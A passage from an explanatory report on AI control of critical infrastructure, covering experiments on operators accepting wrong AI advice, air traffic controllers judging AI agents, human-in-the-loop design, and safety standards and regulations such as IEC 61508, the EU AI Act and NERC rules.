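| Reactor temperature control fails, with a flood of alarms | High | More alarms acknowledged, but no clear change in errors |

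In the hardest case, participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague outside the control room fixed the cooling. Operators would most want help in this case, but the AI gave no clear benefit. Each group in the comparison had only 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Alarm prioritization did seem to reduce errors in this case (*p* = 0.034), but the evidence is fairly weak because the team made about 30 comparisons between the groups with and without prioritization, and one or two would probably pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

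In a related analysis of 41 people on the same simulated plant, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) found that participants' pupils were 5% to 9% smaller when they had the AI's help, a sign of lower mental effort. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Lower effort could mean that people had more attention left for checking the AI, or that they were checking it less. In an earlier trial on the same plant, participants acted faster with AI advice but did worse when researchers asked them about the state of the plant during the task, which suggests that they were checking less.

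These experiments measured how well people used advice that was meant to help. They did not test whether people would notice bad advice.

### What people do with wrong advice

Experiments outside infrastructure have tested whether people catch an AI's errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong recommendations on patterns that were 60% dark. The table shows how often people misclassified those patterns.

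| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI advice, with a warning that it could be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| No AI | 4% | 6% |

The patterns were easy, since people without the AI rarely got them wrong in the first phase. The warning made little difference at first. It helped more in the second phase, but warned participants still made over twice as many errors as those who had worked alone.

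Professional training may not stop people from following wrong advice either. *AISIM* tested an AI tool for medical diagnosis on general practitioners and radiologists. When the AI's top three suggestions were all wrong, the odds that a doctor's diagnosis agreed with the AI were about 3.8 times as high with the tool as without it. The doctors' experience made no clear difference.

Neither task resembles running a pump, so the exact rates would not carry over to a control room. They can still illustrate the problem. Suppose one in 1,000 of the tank AI's commands is wrong, and operators catch two thirds of the wrong ones, about as many as the participants with AI advice did in the first phase of the pattern task. Suppose they also reject 1% of the good commands. Of the 35,040 commands in a year:

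- About 35 are wrong. Operators catch 23 and approve 12.
- About 35,005 are right. Operators reject 350 of them.

So 15 out of every 16 refusals would be mistakes. Operators who learned this might reasonably refuse less often, and would then catch fewer wrong commands. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of human oversight has to measure both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

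Explanations from an AI don't reliably help operators catch wrong commands. The same paper describes a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites other studies that link over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. CISA recommends that operators request explanations from AI systems, but calls it an open question whether current techniques are adequate for OT.

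Showing operators how confident the AI is may work better. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), seeing confidence levels helped people rely on the AI when it was right and avoid relying on it when it was wrong, while a chart of its past performance did not. This works only if the AI's confidence falls when it is wrong. A controller trained in a digital twin that has the wrong floor area for a tank could be just as confident about a fill that overflows the tank as about a safe one.

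People can also trust automation too little. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) reports that operators sometimes switch off advanced process control because they do not understand or trust its actions. If the automation was right, the plant loses its benefits.

### How air traffic controllers judge an agent

Air traffic controllers are a useful comparison because they already check software all day. Carvell and colleagues note that current tools warn of conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. No system in use automates the decision.

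For *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter and Rouncefield observed work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers. The controllers learned from experience and from colleagues which unusual situations a tool handled badly. They also used their understanding of how it worked and compared it with other tools when in doubt, rather than simply trusting or distrusting it. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone.

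Controllers adjusted their trust in colleagues in a similar way. A controller might use shortcuts and leave some agreements unspoken with a familiar, experienced colleague, but would work more cautiously and spell things out with someone newly qualified.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports another November study, in which controllers thought aloud as they watched Hawk and Falcon direct simulated traffic. Instructors had graded the same two agents in the UK airspace twin. The display highlighted the other aircraft that the agent treated as relevant to its decision and listed its recent instructions. For Falcon, it also showed each aircraft's planned route. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next instruction, so controllers had to infer its intentions.

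The highlighting helped the controllers find specific faults. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers considered this too slow to matter. They also could not understand why Hawk kept steering another aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. Overall, they found Hawk easier to follow than Falcon, whose full plans were useful but gave them a lot to interpret.

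The controllers trusted an agent when it controlled traffic as a competent professional would, and they often judged that the agents fell short. Repeated mistakes lowered their trust further. Seeing an agent's reasoning was not enough to make them trust it, even if it was also safe.

This is encouraging, because the controllers based their trust on the agents' behavior rather than the quality of the display. But the findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part or what share of bad instructions they caught. The controllers were also there to find faults and had no traffic of their own to manage. A controller who has watched an agent work well for months may look less closely.

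Questionnaires about trust don't show whether an operator would reject a wrong command, such as a bad course for a ship. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveyed maritime professionals after they used a collision-avoidance assistant in two scenarios. Their trust was neither low nor firmly established, and it had no clear link to age or experience at sea.

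### Skill and authority

CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills that staff need when the AI fails. CIGRE adds that with less human oversight, people may understand less about how the AI's decisions affect the grid. Both warnings are plausible, but testing them directly would require following operators for months or years, and the experiments above were short.

UK air traffic controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, according to Procter and Rouncefield, who note that this requirement could become a problem if controllers only supervise an agent. In the tank example, if the AI runs the pump for 99% of a 30-day month, about seven hours of manual control remain, or less than an hour and a half for each of five operators. Giving each of them 14 hours would take 70 hours, or about 10% of the month. Less practice might be enough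 for a pump, which is simpler than a busy sector of airspace, but the operators are unlikely to get enough unless it is scheduled.

An operator's skill makes little difference if they cannot act on it. Taum Sauk's superintendent reportedly felt pressure from his bosses after lowering the reservoir's level. An operator who refuses an AI's money-saving command could face similar pressure every day, because it is easy to measure the lost savings but not the harm from an accident that was avoided.

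Legal liability can also encourage operators to accept an AI's commands. *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working paper from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, discusses liability and skills together. If controllers expect more blame for overruling a correct AI than for accepting a wrong one, they have a reason to accept. Operators also need another way to run the system if they refuse a command. At the tank, they can realistically refuse the AI's command only because the float switch can run the pump.

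### Should a person stay in the loop?

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) when no person is in the loop. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They argue that people who take part in decisions provide context, help catch errors and stay in practice.

The opposing argument is that routine approval becomes a formality, because an operator who has accepted 10,000 good commands has little reason to study the next one closely. On this view, it is safer to let the AI act within strict automatic limits while people supervise the whole process and handle exceptions. ENEOS eventually took roughly this approach at its distillation column.

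The evidence is mixed on whether operators can catch wrong commands. People can notice problems that automatic checks miss, as Hawk's assessor did even though no aircraft came too close. They can also get information from outside the system. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose a diversion airport using software that did not consider heavy traffic at Hanover. Most of the pilots who rejected Hanover did so because of the traffic, and some said they would ask air traffic control about it.

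No one can approve commands during a 75-second grid collapse, and people accepted wrong advice in the experiments. Both are reasons to use automatic limits, as is the long service of ENEOS' column. But automatic limits can fail too, as Rafy's guard did when its model of the grid was wrong.

None of these studies compares how many harmful commands get through each of the two arrangements on the same plant. Researchers could make that comparison in a simulator, and it would be more useful than another survey of operators' trust.

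The disagreement may be smaller in practice than it sounds. CISA also suggests adding points for human intervention when a safety threshold is crossed or an alternative sensor disagrees, which still allows automatic control the rest of the time. For the tank, it seems sensible to let the AI choose routine setpoints within tight limits. People should approve the rare decisions that can wait, such as raising a limit, installing a new version of the AI or returning control to it after a fault. An operator who reviews three such requests a week can give each one far more attention than an operator who reviews 96 setpoints a day.

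### Designs that help

An approval screen should show the digital twin's prediction beside a measurement the AI did not use. For example, the tank's pressure sensor might be stuck at 5.20 m when the true level is 5.80 m, and the AI might propose full pumping while the town is drawing 0.05 m³/s.

| Source | Level now | Predicted level in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor and digital twin | 5.20 m | 5.65 m |
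| Radar sensor and level equation | 5.80 m | 6.25 m, above the rim |

When two sensors measuring the same thing in a tank disagree, an operator can see that something is wrong without understanding the AI. Software can compare the sensors faster, so it should block the AI's command when they disagree by more than their normal errors. The operator must then find out which sensor is right, perhaps by looking into the tank.

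When there is enough time, operators could write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* proposes this order to reduce compliance with wrong advice. Writing down an answer first would be tedious for every pump setting but reasonable for a few important decisions a week.

The display should also make clear who is in control. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié and Kebir, 2026) describes an interface that shows what the automation is doing, what it proposes and who is responsible for each task, and gives only brief reasons. In this design, the automation is limited to supporting controllers. Veyrié and Kebir held workshops with expert controllers to work out which tasks to delegate, when to hand over control and how far ahead to show the automation's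 plans.

Simulator exercises can test whether approval works if they include wrong proposals. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a similar test in which clinicians received unsafe treatment recommendations from an AI tool. At the tank, some wrong proposals should be obvious and others should look reasonable unless the operator checks the radar sensor. If operators caught 29 out of 29, the tank's owners could be 95% confident that operators catch at least 90% of such proposals under exercise conditions, because a 90% catch rate would produce a perfect score just under 5% of the time (0.9^29). The exercises should also include many good proposals, or operators could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

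Regular drills without the AI would keep manual skills in use. Once a month, each operator could run the real pump by hand for a shift, with the high-level switch still active and the level kept well below the rim. Operators should practise rarer problems, such as a stuck sensor during a hard fill, in the simulator. Some drills should start without warning, with the AI already making a mistake, because an operator told to take over at 10:00 doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong.

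## What proof do regulators and standards ask for?

An owner who wants an AI controller to run the tank's pump may have to convince people who took no part in building it that it is safe. How much proof they can demand depends on whether they are applying a binding rule, a technical standard or voluntary guidance. Binding rules come from a legislature or regulator, which can fine a company or stop it from operating. Technical standards are written by committees of engineers and bind an operator only if a law, license or contract adopts them, while voluntary guidance isn't binding.

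### Failure rates for safety equipment

The main standard for automatic safety equipment is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Under both, engineers start with a hazard, such as an overflow, and work out how reliable the equipment that prevents it must be. They express the result as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

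| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for equipment that acts at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for equipment that acts more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the tank's owners accept one overflow in 5,000 years, and the other layers of protection let a dangerous order through once in ten years. The high-level switch can then fail at most 0.2% of the times it is needed (10/5,000), which is in the SIL 2 range.

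The owners have to support that figure with failure data and regular tests. A hidden fault lasts until the next test, so for a single switch

average chance of failing ≈ rate of hidden failures × time between tests / 2

If the switch develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and staff test it every year, it fails 1% of the time, which is too often. Testing it every two months lowers this to about 0.17%.

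An AI controller can make an unchanged switch inadequate by raising the safety integrity level (SIL) it has to meet. If the AI relies on the switch to end a hard fill every night, the switch acts far more often than once a year, so the hourly column applies. One overflow in 5,000 years is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which requires SIL 3.

The AI controller would normally be part of the plant's ordinary control system, which IEC 61511 allows to be less rigorous than the safety equipment. Unless engineers build that system to the safety standard, they cannot assume that it fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), or that it makes a hazard more than ten times rarer. A learned controller may therefore run a pump, but engineers can claim little risk reduction from it, even if its operating record is excellent.

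### Why learned components fit badly

Failure rates suit parts that wear out, but a software bug produces the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. IEC 61508 therefore judges software mostly by how engineers develop it. They write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test the code against the requirements. The recommended techniques become stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). The 2010 edition lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above.

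Requirements are hard to trace in a neural network because the training data and the reward take the place of written requirements. In the tank's controller, for example, no line of code corresponds to the rule "do not pump at full power above 5.30 m". Retraining can change every number in the network, so test results for the old version may not apply to the new one. The network's error rate also depends on the conditions it operates in.

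Tests could in principle replace some of the missing evidence. By the same formula as for shadow mode, a learned shutoff would have to handle about 300 independent emergencies without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that it meets SIL 3 would take about 3,000. Engineers could run that many in a digital twin, but the result would then depend on the twin's accuracy. For a function that acts continuously, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour would take 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on one tank.

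ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, addresses the problem by offering a way to classify AI, but it sets no requirements. One of its scales runs from AI that makes decisions inside a safety function to AI that designers have separated well enough that it cannot affect safety. The tank's controller falls between the two, because it is outside the high-level switch but can make the switch act more often.

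A second scale describes how well engineers can assure the technology. Class I covers AI that existing safety standards can handle. For Class II, engineers can fill the gaps in those standards with additional methods. For Class III, they know of no sufficient set of methods. ISO and IEC followed the report with work on TS 22440, a technical specification meant to add requirements and worked examples. It would rank below a full international standard.

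### Security levels

IEC 62443 is the main family of standards for protecting control systems from intruders. Engineers divide a plant into zones, list the connections between them and choose a security level for each zone and connection. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, level 2 against simple deliberate attacks, level 3 against attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 against such attackers who also have large resources.

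At the tank, the evidence would include a network diagram, a list of accounts and what each may do, proof that devices check who sent a message, and logs of security events. The security levels look like SILs but rank attackers by skill and resources, because nobody can calculate how often an intruder will fail. A plant could reach security level 4 even if its tank-level sensor reads 0.20 m too low or its AI controller sends dangerous commands from its own properly protected account.

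### The nine agencies' guidance

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published joint guidance specifically on AI in operational technology (OT). Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the guidance, which sets out four principles, with contributions from companies including BP and Cisco.

| Principle | Some of the advice | Evidence the tank's owners could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Understand AI | Train staff, and agree with suppliers who is responsible for each stage of the system's life | Training records and a signed list of duties |
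| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Check first whether established technology would meet the need, and find out what AI vendors have built into their products | A comparison with a conventional controller, and a list of software components |
| Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks | Assign roles, carry out audits, and test the AI outside the live plant first | Audit and test reports |
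| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | List every AI component and everything that relies on it, log inputs and outputs, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | An inventory, logs and a tested fallback |

The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because the models can make up plausible but false information. This does not rule out using language models for office work such as maintenance planning. The agencies are less definite about other kinds of AI, warning that AI "may not be reliable enough" to make critical industrial decisions independently.

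The agencies' testing sequence starts with quick simulations, moves to hardware-in-the-loop tests, and ends on the live plant. The AI moves to the live plant only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere, but the agencies do not define how many hours or what error rate that requires.

A fictional example in the guidance has the same weakness. A company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. For accuracy, it requires only that detection be "reliable" and false alarms "rare". A vendor could meet every numerical target and still disagree with the company about how many missed failures are acceptable.

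The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that auditors may struggle to trace its decisions. They recommend three documents from the European standards body ETSI, all about security rather than physical safety. The guidance is voluntary and does not replace existing requirements.

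### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to serve as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The obligations for these systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since July 27, postponed them. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the new date is December 2, 2027 for critical infrastructure and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU product safety law covers.

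Once the obligations apply, the developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document its data and design, build in automatic logging, and allow for human oversight. The developer must also state the system's accuracy and the method used to measure it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. For critical infrastructure, developers assess their own compliance without an outside examiner. Operators must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and representative, which is the closest the Act comes to a rule about the tank's sensors.

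Whether the tank's AI controller is high-risk depends on the meaning of "safety component". Under the European Union's amended definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or automation does not qualify, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does, even if its developer sells it as a way to save electricity.

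The European Commission issued draft guidelines on the high-risk category on May 19, 2026. They are not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The table gives examples from the draft, as summarized in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
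| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in data to monitor grid stability or shutdown procedures | Forecasting demand to optimize a grid that has separate safety functions |
| Water and gas | Acting as a pressure sensor in a water monitoring system | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analyzing traffic flow without directly changing how staff manage it |

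By this reasoning, the tank's owners could argue that their controller only saves money and that the independent high-level switch handles safety. They might then have to produce more evidence for a learned detector that raises alarms than for the AI that controls the pump. A regulator could answer that the switch sometimes fails, so a bad command still endangers people. The draft predates the final amendment by about seven weeks, so the Commission may still change its examples.

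Two other limits narrow the Act's reach. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft covers an infrastructure system only if its operator is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a large water company and exempt at a small one. Systems already in use before December 2, 2027 are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2, 2030.

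### Control rooms on the North American grid

NERC's reliability standards are binding in the United States and much of Canada. They mostly regulate tasks, not particular technologies, so a grid operator that uses AI in its control room has the same duties as one that uses ordinary software.

Several of these duties address failures from the 2003 blackout. Under TOP-010, transmission operators need a procedure for judging the quality of real-time data and showing it to control-room staff. They also need a monitor that warns staff when the alarm software fails. FirstEnergy lacked such a monitor. Other standards require certified system operators, access controls on important computers, and records of changes to those computers' software.

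MOD-033 requires planners to compare their models' simulations with the grid's actual behavior at least once every 24 months. They must also write their own guidelines for deciding which differences are unacceptable. The standards that FERC ordered for solar plants, wind farms and batteries add validation duties.

An AI tool that recommends switching a line therefore has to run on a protected computer, use data of known quality and report to a certified operator. These standards do not set a minimum accuracy for its recommendations, so a control room could comply with a tool that was wrong one time in ten, as long as its operators caught the errors.

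### Stricter demands in nuclear power and aviation

US nuclear rules require a reactor's owner to show that the emergency cooling system could handle an accident. For decades, the analysis had to assume the reactor was already running at 102% of its licensed power, in case the instruments read low. Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has let owners assume less than 102% if they demonstrate that their instruments are accurate enough.

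An owner with better evidence can therefore get permission to run closer to the limit, much as the tank's monitor can allow more pumping if the level sensor is more accurate. But the evidence can be wrong. At Byron, the worst-case estimate of 102.62% exceeded even the traditional allowance.

Nuclear rules also require safety systems to be independent of ordinary controls. An AI that optimizes a pump elsewhere in the plant would face a much easier review than one that decides when to shut down the reactor. In 2024, the commission and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint, non-binding guidance on AI in nuclear applications.

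Aviation requires an even lower failure rate. On a large passenger aircraft, a failure that would probably destroy the plane must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by test flights alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Certification therefore relies heavily on analysis and on tracing critical software to written requirements, which is difficult with a neural network. European aviation guidance on machine learning has so far focused on AI that assists or works with people, and much less on AI that acts alone.

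### What regulators know about AI in use

Regulators can apply these requirements only to AI they know about. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission's *Order Initiating Proceeding* gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI in their operations. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says the utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI.

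The commission's concerns included invented information, cyberattacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness". Most of the uses already known were far from closed-loop control. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyze drone data on vegetation near its lines. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find room on the grid for large customers.

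The order's definition of AI includes predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it covers both a forecast and a pump controller. An inventory of uses and model types is a sensible start, but it might not show how much authority each system has. The inventory would be more useful if utilities also reported which systems can send commands, how often safety functions override them, and when staff last tested the fallback.

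Practice has moved ahead of the rules elsewhere too. In their Carnegie study, Pendleton and colleagues compare the adoption of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet; utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The study recommends that federal and state governments, companies and other organizations start applying established practices for introducing risky technology now, before AI becomes too costly to change or remove. They expect investment in AI to be strong enough to absorb the extra cost of these practices.

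New York's order fits that advice, since regulators can more easily ask for evidence before a utility depends on a system. But the state's list of uses so far gives little sign that utilities there have given AI direct control of equipment. The case for acting early rests more on how AI use is expected to develop than on harm it has already done there.

### No accepted threshold for a twin's accuracy

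The table compares the evidence that each document calls for. The AI Act's row applies only to high-risk systems, from December 2027.

| Document | Status | Sensors | Digital twin | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC standards | Binding | Procedure for judging data quality | Regular comparison of planning models with the grid, against the planner's own guidelines | Certified operators, but no accuracy test for AI |
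| US nuclear rules | Binding | Allowance for error in measured power | Justified methods for safety analysis | Safety systems independent of ordinary controls |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Relevant, representative input data | No separate test for a twin | Stated accuracy, logs and human oversight |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Technical standards | Failure data and regular tests for safety sensors | No accuracy threshold | Failure rate for each safety function |
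| IEC 62443 | Technical standards | Protection against tampering | Protection against intruders | Authenticated accounts with limited permissions |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Checks against other sensors | Tests in simulation before use, with no pass mark | Safe operating limits and a fallback |

The clearest gap in the table is for digital twins. No document sets a general limit on how far a twin may differ from the plant before engineers stop using it to train or check an AI controller, whereas a safety switch has to meet a known failure rate. For example, the developers of Britain's air traffic twin could report detailed error figures but had no pass mark to compare them with.

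A fixed error threshold for digital twins would stop owners from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. It would also let buyers compare vendors, regulators reject a twin on clear grounds, and engineers know when to withdraw one that has drifted. Without a threshold, a company under pressure to keep saving money can describe the latest error as acceptable.

The main objection is that no single error limit suits every use, since an error that is harmless in a half-full tank can cause an overflow near the rim. A power grid has thousands of voltages and flows, and a twin's most important error may be in predicting how fast a swing dies out. A limit could also give false confidence. The twin with the wrong floor area has an average error of about 3 cm in ordinary hours, so it would pass a 5 cm limit and still let the tank overflow after a hard fill. Once a limit is in the rules, companies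 may tune their twins to pass the test instead of looking for conditions in which the twins fail.

These objections are strong against a universal threshold but weaker against a rule for deriving one. A regulator could require owners to derive the threshold from the plant's physical margin, commit to it before testing, and then meet it in the hardest conditions the AI may create. Suppose the tank's owners want to let the AI plan fills up to a predicted level of 5.50 m. The high-level switch is at 5.75 m, so the margin is 0.25 m. Sensor error may account for 0.10 m of that, so the twin's prediction can be off by at most 0.15 m. With the wrong floor area, the twin is off by 0.24 m over a two-hour hard fill, so it fails. If the owners corrected the area and showed that the remaining error never exceeded 0.05 m in such fills, they could let the AI plan fills up to 5.60 m.

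US grid planners already have to write down which differences between their model and the grid they consider unacceptable, so the first step would be small. Review is harder, because someone outside the company has to judge whether the margin is right and the test conditions are hard enough. A state commission that has only just asked its utilities where they use AI may not yet have the staff to do this.
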